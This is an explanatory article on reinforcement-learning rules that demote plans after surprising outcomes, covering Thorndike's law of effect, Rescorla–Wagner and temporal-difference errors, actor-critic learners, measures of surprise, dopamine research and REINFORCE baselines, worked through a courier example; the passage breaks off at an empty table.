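# Reinforcement learning that demotes plans after surprising outcomes: how the learning rules work and where they fail

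## What it means to demote a plan after a surprise

In reinforcement learning, an animal, a person or a computer program tries something, receives a reward, and becomes more or less likely to do it again depending on the reward. Nobody shows the learner the right answer, so it has to find out by trial and error which actions are rewarded. Psychologists studied this in cats and rats decades before computer scientists wrote algorithms for it. AI companies now use such algorithms to train language models, the systems that write text and code.

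Many of these learning rules rank a plan lower when its outcome surprises the learner. The literature has no single name for them. Psychologists discuss the law of effect, neuroscientists discuss prediction errors, and machine-learning researchers mostly refer to particular algorithms. "Surprise-based demotion" is not an established term, but it describes what the rules have in common. "Surprise" here can mean that the outcome was worse than the learner expected, or only that it was different.

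The learning rules all repeat the same steps. The learner chooses a plan, which is a sequence of actions scored as one unit, according to its policy, the rule that gives the probability of choosing each plan. For a language model, a plan is one complete response. The learner predicts the total reward the plan will bring (the expectation), carries out the plan, and receives the actual total reward (the return). It then compares the return with the expectation and updates. An update that lowers the plan's score or the probability of choosing it is a demotion, and one that raises either is a promotion.

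A learner keeps scores for its plans because working out the best one in advance can take too much computation. Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014) point out in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* that the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two choices at each junction, ten junctions make 1,024 routes and twenty make more than a million. Scoring the plans it has tried takes much less computation, but the scores become reliable only after a lot of experience.

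Take a courier with two roads across town. The main road always pays 20. The shortcut pays 50 on half of all trips and nothing on the other half, when a blockage makes the parcel late. Each road is a plan and the fee is its return. The shortcut averages 25, so it is the better plan for a courier who wants the most money over many trips. (A courier who must have 20 by tonight has a good reason to take the main road, but for that courier the fee is the wrong measure of reward.)

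Suppose that the courier knows these averages and currently takes each road half the time. Today the courier takes the shortcut, expects 25, gets 0, and cuts the shortcut's probability from 50% to 45%. That demotion moves the courier away from the better road, even though the trip did pay 25 less than expected. The rule still works because the fee is 25 above expectation on the other half of the trips, and an equal promotion then cancels the demotion. It therefore matters a great deal whether a good surprise counts in a plan's favour.

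### Worse than expected, or other than expected

The reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected, so its sign is negative when the reward is less than expected and positive when it is more. Outcome surprise is how far the outcome departs from the prediction in either direction, so it has no sign. *How Prediction Errors Shape Perception, Attention, and Motivation* (2012) explains the difference through perception, where a sight or sound can be more or less surprising but not better or worse than expected. A learner also needs the sign to choose between actions.

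Four cases show where the two measures differ. The table applies each case to the courier, with the added assumption that the courier has learned from long roadworks to expect nothing from the shortcut.

| Case | The courier's trip | Update by reward prediction error | Update that penalises outcome surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected good | Main road: expects 20, gets 20 | No change | No change |
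| Unexpected good | Shortcut: expects 25, gets 50 | Promotion | Demotion |
| Expected bad | Shortcut during roadworks: expects 0, gets 0 | No change | No change |
| Unexpected bad | Shortcut: expects 25, gets 0 | Demotion | Demotion |

Only the windfall separates the two columns, but the courier meets it on every second shortcut trip. The shortcut never actually pays 25. A courier with a perfectly accurate expectation is therefore off by 25 each time, and a rule that penalises outcome surprise demotes the better road after every single trip while the main road loses nothing. (The "no change" during roadworks does not mean that the road is in favour. Earlier disappointments have already brought its score down.)

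Hoy, Steiner and Knight (2021), in *Single-trial modeling separates multiple overlapping prediction errors during reward processing*, included all four cases in one experiment. Their 32 participants watched lights move around a circle and pressed a button when they judged that the circuit was complete. The software adjusted the margin for error so that people won about 83% of trials in easy blocks and about 18% in hard ones. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the average outcome in an easy block is about 0.65. A loss is then about 1.65 below expectation, while a win is only 0.35 above it. In hard blocks the sizes are reversed, so a win is the larger surprise.

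The team recorded electrical activity from the scalp and analysed wins and losses separately. They found two overlapping responses, one to losses and one to wins, each of which followed the size of the error. In the pooled data, these had looked like a signed error, because the signal about 216 milliseconds after the feedback was lower for worse-than-expected outcomes and higher for better ones. Pooling can therefore make a response to surprise look like a response to disappointment. Signed responses do exist in the brain, though. *Asymmetric coding of reward prediction errors* (2023) reports recordings from inside the human brain that showed intermingled populations of cells, some of which responded to the size of an error and others only to errors in one direction.

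Before the recordings were made, some early psychologists had already proposed replacing pleasure and pain with something like agreement, so that an act persists if its result confirms what the animal was prepared for. *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect* (Postman, 1947) reports the reply of a critic, Stephens. An animal that stumbles on something valuable will repeat what it did, even though the result confirmed no expectation, and it may drop an act whose result was unpleasant but exactly as expected. Both points seem right, and the courier's 50 is an example of the first. Unless predictability is valuable in itself, surprise is a poor reason to demote a plan when it doesn't show whether the outcome was better or worse than expected.

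### Thorndike's law of effect

The idea that outcomes make actions more or less likely to be repeated goes back to the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who watched cats learn to escape from puzzle boxes. The cats improved gradually, with no sign of sudden insight, and the National Academy of Sciences memoir of Thorndike describes the process as stamping responses in or out. Thorndike stated this as the law of effect in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). A response closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly tied to the situation and more likely to recur, while discomfort weakens the tie. The stronger the satisfaction or discomfort, the bigger the change.

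Timing mattered too. Thorndike expected a cat to learn quickly if the door opened one second after it turned a button, and almost certainly never to learn if the door took 500 seconds. An electric shock ten or twenty seconds after an act would have little or no effect on that act.

Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often tries to keep, and an annoying state as one that it commonly avoids or abandons. Postman saw a risk of circularity, because the experimenter may be able to tell what satisfies an animal only by watching what it learns. A reinforcement-learning program does not have this problem, because its builder sets the reward beforehand.

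Thorndike's law of effect does not include expectation. *After the Puzzle Boxes* (Hearst, 1999) stresses that Thorndike's animals did not come to expect anything. Satisfaction or annoyance strengthened or weakened the bond between a situation and a response and then played no further part. Under this law, the main road would gain strength every time it gave its usual reward of 20, and an unpleasant result would weaken a response even if the animal could have foreseen it. The law therefore demotes responses after bad outcomes, and rules that demote them after surprises came later.

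Thorndike also gave up half of his law of effect. Around 1930 he ran new experiments and admitted, "I was wrong." In one type of study, chicks chose among three alleys. One led to a minute in a large compartment with grain and other chicks, and the other two led to 30 seconds of confinement in a small space. In another, people answered long lists of words with a number or another word, and the experimenter announced "right" or "wrong". In both, reward made a choice more likely, but punishment did little or nothing to make it less likely. Thorndike concluded that punishment, if it works at all, works indirectly, by making behaviour more variable until something earns a reward.

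The tests were not very good. Half a minute of isolation is a mild punishment compared with a reward of a minute of food and company. Thorndike's son Robert, who ran many of the chick studies, recalled that chicks were often reluctant to enter any alley just after confinement, and the scoring excluded those trials. Hearst notes that excluding them would hide some of the effect of punishment.

The word experiments had a statistical flaw. Thorndike compared the number of repeated "wrong" answers with the number expected from random guessing, which is 20% when there are five possible answers. But people favour some answers, and repeat them more often than chance even without feedback. Suppose someone would repeat an answer 35% of the time without feedback, but repeats it 25% of the time after hearing "wrong". The punishment has weakened the answer by ten percentage points, but seems to have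 strengthened it when compared with 20%. Postman reports that experimenters who measured the natural rate of repetition found that "wrong" weakened answers about as much as "right" strengthened them, although Thorndike and his associates still found no weakening when they allowed for favourites. Stephens found that the effect also depended on a habit's initial strength. "Wrong" clearly weakened strong habits, but a habit already close to zero has little room to fall.

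Later work with stronger punishments provided further evidence against the retreat. According to Solomon (1964), punishing a response that an animal had learned for reward can suppress it temporarily, partly or completely, and the intensity of the punishment alone can determine which. Punishment can certainly weaken behaviour, then, but it is much less clear that it works as the exact opposite of reward. One reason for doubt, unrelated to pain, is that punishment doesn't identify what to do instead. If a question has ten possible answers, being told "right" identifies the correct one, while being told "wrong" still leaves nine. The same problem applies to a policy. Its probabilities must add up to one, so any probability a demoted plan loses has to go to other plans, and the bad outcome doesn't show which of them should get it.

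The courier's 0 is not a punishment in the animal researchers' sense, either. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (2018) distinguishes extinction, in which a response stops producing its reward, from punishment, in which the response still produces the reward but also something aversive, such as a shock. A learner that receives reward as a single number gets 0 whether a fee of 25 is missing or is paid and offset by a fine of 25, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. Animals learn different things from extinction and punishment, so results from shock experiments may not carry over to algorithms.

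### What a surprise can change

Expectation became part of learning theory through an experiment on rats. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how the psychologist Leon Kamin first trained the animals until one signal fully predicted an outcome, then presented a second signal together with the first. The rats learned little about the second signal, although the outcome followed it just as closely. An outcome the animal already predicts teaches it nothing more, and theorists concluded that the gap between prediction and result drives learning.

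A surprise can change the plan's score, the learner's expectation, and the speed of learning. Suppose the courier expects to earn 25 on the shortcut and earns 0. The plan's score may fall, so that the courier takes the shortcut less often. The courier may also expect less from it. If the expectation moves a tenth of the way toward each new fee, it falls to 22.5. Finally, the courier may decide that the town has changed and learn faster, moving the expectation three tenths of the way on each trip.

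In some rules, the score and the expectation are the same number. Gershman and colleagues describe the modern descendant of the law of effect as a look-up table of predicted future reward for each action in each situation. Lowering an entry demotes that action, because the learner favours the actions with the highest entries. Other rules store the policy separately and use the expectation, called a baseline, only to judge how good a return was.

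Expectations also let an agent demote a plan without trying it again. Gershman and colleagues cite a study in which rats learned to press a lever for sucrose and later, away from the lever, received sucrose paired with illness. The rats then pressed less, even though nothing bad had ever followed a press. Rats trained for much longer kept pressing, as the law of effect predicts.

Unsigned surprise is usually used to set the speed of learning. In *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (2020), the signed error indicates whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, while its size is thought to control how fast the learner adjusts. On this account, a surprising 50 and a surprising 0 both speed up learning, but the sign still determines whether the expectation rises or falls.

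Researchers disagree on what to call surprise. Bossaerts (2018), in *Formalizing the Function of Anterior Insula in Rapid Adaptation*, objects to using the word for the whole size of the error and reserves it for the part the learner did not anticipate. By that definition, the shortcut never surprises a courier who understands it, because the error is always the 25 the courier expects. This definition seems the better guide to how fast to learn, since one more 0 from an even bet is no evidence that the road has changed.

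People do not reliably make that allowance. In a task that Bossaerts describes, participants predicted the position of a target that sometimes made large jumps. When the jumps lasted, people shifted their forecasts about 80% as far as the best possible forecaster would. When the target jumped back on the next trial, they shifted about three times too far.

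## How surprise is measured and what it changes

### Correcting an expectation

So far the courier has known what each road pays on average. A new courier has to learn it, and the standard rule for doing so comes from a model of animal conditioning that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. In its simplest form, the Rescorla–Wagner update is

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\,(R_t - V_t)$$

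Here $V_t$ is the expectation before trial $t$, $R_t$ is the reward on that trial, and $V_{t+1}$ is the corrected expectation. The difference in brackets is the reward prediction error, usually written $\delta$. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error that the learner corrects on each trial. The expectation hardly changes when $\alpha$ is near 0 and equals the latest reward when $\alpha = 1$.

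Suppose the new courier expects to earn nothing from the shortcut at first, has a learning rate of 0.2, and earns 50, 0 and 50 on the first three trips.

| Trip | Expected | Fee | Error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | +50 | 0 + 0.2 × 50 = 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 50 | +42 | 8 + 0.2 × 42 = 16.4 |

The empty trip produces an error of only −10, because this courier expected only 10. After three trips the expectation is 16.4, still below the 20 that the main road pays, even though the shortcut is the better road and has paid above its average so far. The expectation is also a weighted sum of past fees: 0.2 × 50 for the latest trip, 0.16 × 0 for the one before and 0.128 × 50 for the first. Each fee counts for 80% as much as the one after it.

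Conditioning experiments often present several cues at once, and the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* gives a fuller version of the rule for these cases. The learner predicts $\hat r = \sum_d w_d x_d$, where $x_d$ is 1 if cue $d$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $w_d$ is the reward the learner associates with that cue. Each weight then changes by $\eta x_d (r - \hat r)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\eta$ is the learning rate. All the cues share one error, so if one cue already predicts the reward, the learner's weight for a second cue doesn't change, as in Kamin's experiment with rats. The same formula comes from gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks, which here moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest.

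Researchers still use the rule, which is more than fifty years old. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*, a study of monkeys, fitted the version with a single expectation to the animals' rewards and checked whether dopamine followed the resulting errors.

### Errors before the reward arrives

The Rescorla–Wagner update treats a trial as a single event. A delivery has stages, though, and the courier can find out halfway that things are going badly. The temporal-difference error handles this by comparing successive expectations:

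$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The learner moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ and receives reward $r$. $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ are the total future rewards it expects from each situation. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds $\alpha\delta$ to $V(s)$. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the immediate reward matters and the rule is the same as Rescorla–Wagner.

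The main road runs from the depot over a bridge to the customer, who pays 20. The courier expects nothing at first, so the depot and the bridge both start with a value of 0. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\gamma$ at 0.9, reaching the bridge on the first trip produces no error, but the fee produces an error of 20, which raises the bridge's value to 10. On the second trip, reaching the bridge produces an error of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 before the customer has paid, and the depot's value rises to 4.5. The fee is then 10 more than expected, so the bridge's value rises to 15. On the third trip, the error at the bridge is 0.9 × 15 − 4.5 = 9 and the error at the fee is 5, which raises the depot's value to 9 and the bridge's to 17.5.

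After enough trips, the bridge's value settles at 20 and the depot's at 18, and the errors disappear. If the courier then finds the bridge closed and the job lost, the error is immediately −18. A learner of this kind can therefore begin to demote a choice before the plan is over, without waiting for the fee to go unpaid.

### One error, two corrections

An actor-critic learner has a critic that stores the expectations and an actor that stores the policy. Both learn from the same error, $\delta$. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar give the two updates in *Action-modulated midbrain dopamine activity arises from distributed control policies*. The critic moves its expectation in proportion to $\delta$. The actor changes its policy in proportion to $\delta$ times the gradient of $\log \pi(a|s)$, where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. A positive error therefore makes the action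 just taken more likely, and a negative error makes it less likely.

Say the courier takes each road half the time. The critic makes its prediction at the depot, before the courier picks a road, so it predicts 22.5, the average of the main road's 20 and the shortcut's 25. The courier takes the shortcut and earns 0, for an error of −22.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the critic lowers its prediction to 20.25. The actor stores a preference number for each road and makes each road's probability proportional to $e$ raised to that number. To update the shortcut's preference, it multiplies the error by its own learning rate, say 0.01, and by one minus the shortcut's probability, or 0.5. The shortcut's preference falls by about 0.11, the main road's rises by the same amount, and the probability of taking the shortcut drops from 50% to about 44%.

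If the courier had taken the main road instead, the fee of 20 would have been 2.5 below the critic's estimate of 22.5, and the actor would have demoted the main road slightly, even though that road always pays 20. In an actor-critic, "worse than expected" means worse than the learner usually does from that position, not necessarily worse than the chosen plan usually does.

There is some evidence for this arrangement in people. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning* reports brain scans of 39 volunteers. Errors in the expected value of situations appeared in the regions where an actor-critic would use them. The scans also showed signals for updating the values of individual actions, so the brain probably doesn't rely on an actor-critic alone.

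### Surprise without a sign

Outcome surprise is harder to define. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compared 18 mathematical definitions from the literature and found no consensus on which is right. Two of them matter most here.

Shannon surprise is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the learner gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, so a certain outcome has 0 bits of surprise, a fair coin flip has 1 and a one-in-eight event has 3. Bayesian surprise is how much the outcome changes the learner's beliefs. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new belief and the old one, which is 0 when they are the same and grows as they move apart.

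For example, a veteran courier knows that the shortcut pays 50 on exactly half of all trips and nothing on the rest. A newcomer has heard that it is either a good road, which pays 50 on 80% of trips, or a bad one, which pays 50 on 20%, and considers the two equally likely. Both expect to earn 25 on average, and both think there is a 50% chance that a trip will pay nothing.

| Courier | Fee | Reward prediction error | Shannon surprise | Bayesian surprise |
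|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 0 | −25 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Veteran | 50 | +25 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Newcomer | 0 | −25 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| Newcomer | 50 | +25 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |

After an empty trip, the newcomer's belief that the road is good drops from 50% to 20%, while the veteran learns nothing about the road. Bayesian surprise is the only measure that shows which courier has something to learn, but distinguishing good trips from bad ones requires the reward prediction error.

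The measures can also differ in size. If a customer on the main road pays 21 after years of paying 20, the reward prediction error is only +1, but the Shannon surprise is very large because the courier had given that fee almost no probability. A learner that used Shannon surprise as a penalty would heavily penalize an outcome that was one coin better than expected.

### Surprise as a control on learning speed

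Unsigned surprise makes more sense as a control on the learning rate. In the Pearce–Hall model of 1980, each cue has an associability, a number that determines how fast the animal learns about it. In a common modern version, associability moves after each trial toward the size of the latest error, whatever its sign. The animal therefore learns quickly about a cue whose consequences it can't yet predict and slowly about a fully predictable one. Nicholas Mackintosh had proposed nearly the opposite in 1975, that animals attend to the cues that reliably predict reward. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes a way to test the two accounts by training a cue with highly reliable reward, then using it in a new discrimination. Mackintosh's account predicts faster learning than after unreliable reward, and Pearce–Hall predicts slower learning.

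The shortcut shows a weakness in Pearce–Hall. Because of the shortcut, the veteran's prediction is off by 25 on every trip, so associability stays high even though there is nothing left to learn.

A statistical approach avoids this by separating noise in the rewards from uncertainty about their average. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* derives a learning rate that, for a single cue, equals the learner's uncertainty divided by the sum of that uncertainty and the noise, both measured as variances. The shortcut's fees are always 25 away from their average, so the noise is 25², or 625. If the courier's initial uncertainty is also 625, the learning rate is one half on the first trip, one third on the second and one quarter on the third. Each trip therefore shifts the courier's estimate by a smaller fraction of the error, however large the error is.

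This also explains latent inhibition, in which animals are slow to learn about a cue they have already met many times without reward. The original Rescorla–Wagner rule does not predict this effect, because an animal that expects no reward and gets none makes no prediction error.

A learner whose confidence only ever grows has the reverse problem, because it will react too slowly if the road really does change. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe a third measure, the Bayes Factor surprise, that deals with this case. It is the probability of the outcome if the world has just changed, divided by its probability if nothing has changed. Call it $S$, and let $p_c$ be the chance of a change before any given trial. The best possible learner then blends its old belief with a fresh one, and the weight on the fresh belief is

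$$\frac{mS}{1 + mS}, \qquad m = \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

Suppose a courier believes that the shortcut pays on 90% of trips. The courier would return to even odds if the road had changed, and puts the chance of a change at 5% per trip. After a trip that doesn't pay, $S$ is 0.5/0.1 = 5 and the weight on starting afresh is about 21%. After a trip that pays, $S$ is about 0.56 and the weight is about 3%. The veteran already believes in even odds, so $S$ is 1 whether or not a trip pays, and the weight stays at 5%.

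### Lasting changes and one-off oddities

Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, tested whether people speed up their learning in this way. They also wanted to separate surprise from novelty. If you know a repair firm is collecting your fridge today, the kitchen without it is novel but not surprising. The researchers measured novelty by how rarely a person had seen an image, and surprise by how improbable the image was given the previous image and the action the person had just chosen.

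Twelve participants looked for a goal image by clicking one of four disks under each picture. Three of the ten other pictures were traps that set people back, and nothing along the way indicated progress. Random clicking would have taken about 10,000 actions, but participants needed 118 on average the first time and fewer than 20 from the second search onward. After five searches, the experimenters swapped two of the pictures without telling the participants. The next search took 68 actions on average. Participants quickly found new actions at the swapped pictures and kept using the ones that still worked elsewhere.

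In the best-fitting model, novelty acted like a reward and drove the search before participants had found the goal, and surprise raised the learning rate. Participants mostly chose actions by stored values and used their mental map of the task mainly to detect surprises, although Xu and colleagues had expected them to use it for planning. The study had only 12 participants, so the details of the model are somewhat tentative.

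Liakoni, Lehmann and colleagues (2022), in *Brain signals of a Surprise-Actor-Critic model*, built a learner in which surprise has the opposite effect. Its critic is standard, but its actor multiplies its normal learning rate by $1/(1 + mS)$, so a surprising transition lowers that rate. In the example above, the empty trip that shifted 21% of the courier's belief would cut the actor's learning rate by 21%.

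While in a brain scanner, the 21 participants whose data the team analysed moved among seven images, and about 17% of moves took them to an image they had no reason to expect. The experimenters had told them that these jumps were outliers and that the layout never changed, so the jumps carried no information about which action was best, and the right response was to ignore them. The team also chose most of the unexpected images to be about as close to the goal as the expected ones. This made the surprise large but kept the reward prediction error small, so the team could tell the two signals apart in the scans.

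The evidence for this learner is mixed. A plain actor-critic fitted people's choices about equally well. The scans supported the surprise-modulated version over the plain one, but couldn't distinguish it from a hybrid that plans with a map. In the plain actor-critic, the critic's fitted learning rate was below 0.0001. A critic that slow barely forms expectations, so the choices are weak evidence of whether people were comparing outcomes with a learned expectation.

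In the experiment with the swapped pictures, where the layout had changed, the best-fitting model learned faster after a surprise. In the scanner experiment, where the surprises were outliers, the surprise-modulated actor-critic learned more slowly after one, but the hybrid that fitted the scans about equally well did not. Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019), in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, put both situations into one game. Players placed a shield on a circle to block cannonballs from a cannon they could not see. In one condition, the cannon held its aim for a while and then swung to a random new direction, so a shot far from the previous ones meant the aim had changed. In the other, the aim drifted slowly and an occasional ball landed at a random point on the circle, which did not help predict the next shot.

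People moved the shield further after surprising shots when these signalled a new aim, and less when they were oddities. Surprise had no reliable effect on learning when averaged over the two conditions, so pooling the data would have hidden its effect in each.

In scalp recordings, a brain response called the P300, which peaked about 390 milliseconds after the ball appeared, was larger after both kinds of surprising shot. A larger P300 predicted more learning when the aim could jump and less learning when it couldn't. This reversal was strongest in people who adjusted their behaviour most between the two conditions. The P300 therefore seems to reflect surprise itself, with some later process determining how that surprise affects learning.

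A rule that demotes plans should count the same bad result heavily if the road has closed for good and hardly at all if a lorry broke down that morning. The learner can't tell which happened from the size of the surprise, so it has to know, or find out from later trips, whether such surprises usually last. People adjust in the right direction, but Bossaerts reports that they can still overreact to jumps that don't last.

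Engineers have tried to build the idea into software, with less success so far. In *Deep Intrinsic Surprise-Regularized Control (DISRC)*, Kini, Davay and Polavarapu (2026) set out to scale a game-playing program's updates by surprise. Their program reached its first success sooner than the standard version in one grid world (79 attempts against 118) and later in another (141 against 52). As written, though, the method subtracts a surprise penalty from the reward instead of using surprise to adjust the learning rate. Conflicting results from two small tasks can't show that either the penalty or a surprise-adjusted learning rate helps.

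### What dopamine recordings support

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that cells in the midbrain release into the striatum, a brain region that helps select actions. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared the firing of these cells in monkeys with the temporal-difference error. Dudhabhate and Costa report that between 55% and 80% of the recorded cells matched the theory. These cells fired more after an unexpected reward, kept their usual rate after a fully expected one, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. Once the animal had learned that a cue predicts reward, the extra firing came at the cue. Similarly, over the courier's three trips across the bridge, the error at the fee shrinks from 20 to 5 and a new error appears at the bridge.

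Later experiments tested this calculation. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* describes one by Bayer and Glimcher (2005), in which the influence of past rewards on dopamine firing fell off exponentially, like the weights 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128 in the courier's sum. Eshel and colleagues (2015) found that dopamine cells subtract the expected reward from the actual one rather than dividing by it. There is also evidence that the firing causes learning. When experimenters stimulated dopamine cells during a reward that rats already predicted, the rats learned about an extra cue that they would otherwise have ignored. Briefly silencing the cells had the same effect as a disappointing outcome, which is the case that matters for demotion.

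Together, these findings strongly support the claim that some dopamine cells carry a reward prediction error, but not the claim that dopamine carries nothing else. Dopamine activity matches this error best in the pathway from one part of the midbrain to the lower part of the striatum, and looks quite different in other pathways.

Even in the pathway with the best match, dopamine release doesn't track only reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025), rats first learned that one neutral cue follows another, with no reward involved. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues and, later, errors in predicting reward. A neutral cue can't be better or worse than expected, so this part of the signal looks more like outcome surprise.

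### Surprise about the action

Some dopamine activity accompanies movement, with or without a reward. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar's explanation starts from the fact that the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, share control of the body with other regions. An ordinary actor-critic is an on-policy learner, meaning it learns from actions its own policy chose. If another region moved the arm, the actor-critic may learn the wrong lesson.

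Their solution adds a term for how unusual the action was:

$$\delta^{+} = \delta + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\lVert a - \mu(s) \rVert^2$$

Here $a$ is the action taken, $\mu(s)$ is the action the basal ganglia would typically choose in situation $s$, and $\sigma$ sets how much the difference between them counts. The term comes from assuming that actions are worth less the further they are from the typical one, so an unusual action that earns an ordinary reward has done better than expected.

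Suppose the typical push is 10 units, another region pushes with 13, and $\sigma$ is 1. The action surprise is 3² = 9. If the reward is exactly what the critic expected, $\delta^{+}$ is 9 and the typical push moves toward 13. If the reward falls short by 12, $\delta^{+}$ is −3 and the typical push moves away from 13, so the learner doesn't always copy the other region.

In simulations of steering toward a target and of reaching with a two-jointed arm, learners that used only the reward prediction error failed completely when an outside controller chose every action. The learner with action surprise mastered both tasks, even when the outside controller acted at random. These results show that such a signal would be useful, but neural recordings are needed to determine whether the brain has one.

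Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found a closely related signal in mice, reported in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*. The mice heard a burst of tones and went left or right for a reward, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or mostly low. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse turned toward the side opposite the recording site. This rise shrank as the mouse learned the task. It was smaller when the mouse had just made the same choice after the same sound, and it grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Rewards that were larger or smaller than predicted did not significantly change it. These results fit an action prediction error, the difference between the action taken and the action predicted.

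The signal also drives learning. When the team stimulated dopamine release there as the mice made a choice, the mice gradually came to favour the stimulated choice over the course of the session. Stimulation at the time of the outcome had no such effect. In the team's computer model, a learner with only this signal never mastered the task because it kept repeating its initial random choices. An ordinary actor-critic learned faster with the signal than without it.

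This matters for demotion because a value-free signal strengthens whatever the animal does, whether or not it pays. A run of bad outcomes can't directly weaken a habit that the animal has learned in this way. The reward-based system has to change the behaviour first, and the habit then follows. (The picture is not complete. The same region also responds to threats such as air puffs, and nobody has yet worked out how the two signals fit together.)

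### A challenge from timing

The most direct recent challenge concerns how much an animal learns from each trial. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a tone. Mice that waited about 60 seconds between trials needed 94 trials on average to learn, while mice that waited about 600 seconds needed 8.8. Total training time was about the same, so nine out of ten trials in the 60-second group had apparently added nothing. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials in the 600-second group.

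The proportion held for gaps from 30 to 600 seconds but not at 3,600 seconds, where mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3. Several controls ruled out simpler explanations. Mice given only six short-gap trials a day learned as slowly per trial as the other short-gap mice, and adding tones to the long gaps made no difference.

Standard temporal-difference models don't predict this, because they leave the learning rate for the modeller to choose. The team's own model, ANCCR, learns backwards. At each reward, it updates an estimate of how often the cue came before, and then converts this into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

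$$p(\text{reward} \mid \text{cue}) = p(\text{cue} \mid \text{reward}) \times \frac{p(\text{reward})}{p(\text{cue})}$$

The two parts cover the same stretch of the past only if each reward counts for more when rewards are rare, and the proportion follows from this. In such a model, the reward forecast from a cue can still fall without any reward prediction error, because $p(\text{cue})$ rises relative to $p(\text{reward})$ if the cue keeps appearing and the reward doesn't.

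The experiment is a serious problem for any model that tracks the number of trials but not elapsed time, though it may not rule out prediction errors. When Burke and colleagues gave a temporal-difference model the learning rates that ANCCR implies, it matched the behaviour much more closely. It still needed more total training time at longer gaps and did not reproduce the final size of the dopamine response. Part of the problem is therefore the learning rate, which the Rescorla–Wagner update does not explain.

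## Scoring whole plans against an expected reward

An actor-critic can demote a choice halfway through a plan only if its critic has learned what return to expect from each situation along the way. That is a lot to learn when the plan is a page of text and every new word creates a new situation. A simpler method compares the total return with one expected reward after the plan ends, then promotes or demotes the whole plan. Many of the rules that now train language models on mathematics and programming problems work this way.

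### REINFORCE

Ronald Williams published the basic rule, REINFORCE, in 1992. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the policy chooses plan $y$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the policy, and let $R(y)$ be the plan's return (or its average, if the return varies). The policy then earns on average

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)$$

The learner wants the gradient of $J$, the direction in which changing $\theta$ raises the average return fastest. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, and the gradient of $\log \pi$ is the gradient of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$, so

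$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

The last expression is an average over plans that the policy itself would choose. The learner can therefore estimate it by trying plans, without listing every possible one. After each plan it makes the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\bigl(R(y) - b\bigr)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

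where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $b$ is the baseline, which is 0 in the plainest version. The difference $R(y) - b$ is the advantage. It does the same job as the error in the actor's update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the baseline as an expectation, so the rule promotes plans that did better than expected and demotes those that did worse.

Without a baseline, a courier whose fees are never negative can't demote the road just taken. A trip on the shortcut that earns nothing leaves the probabilities unchanged, and every fee of 20 promotes the main road. The courier still comes to prefer the shortcut in the long run, because the shortcut's promotions are larger and each one lowers the main road's probability. So with non-negative rewards, REINFORCE can demote the plan just taken only if it uses a baseline. This raises the question of whether the choice of baseline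 also affects which plan the learner ends up preferring.

### Why the baseline drops out

On average it has no effect. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives a short proof. The baseline contributes this much to the average update, apart from its minus sign:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,b\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

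The probabilities always add up to one, so no change in $\theta$ can alter their sum, and the baseline's contributions from different plans cancel.

The courier's policy stores a preference number for the shortcut, called a logit. If the courier takes the shortcut with probability $p$, the gradient of the chosen road's log-probability with respect to that logit is $1-p$ after a shortcut trip and $-p$ after a main-road trip. When the courier takes each road half the time, the update rule therefore multiplies the advantage by 0.5 after a shortcut trip and by −0.5 after a main-road trip. The table gives the change in the shortcut's logit, before multiplying by the learning rate.

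| Baseline | Shortcut pays 50 (25% of trips) | Shortcut pays 0 (25%) | Main road pays 20 (50%) | Average change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
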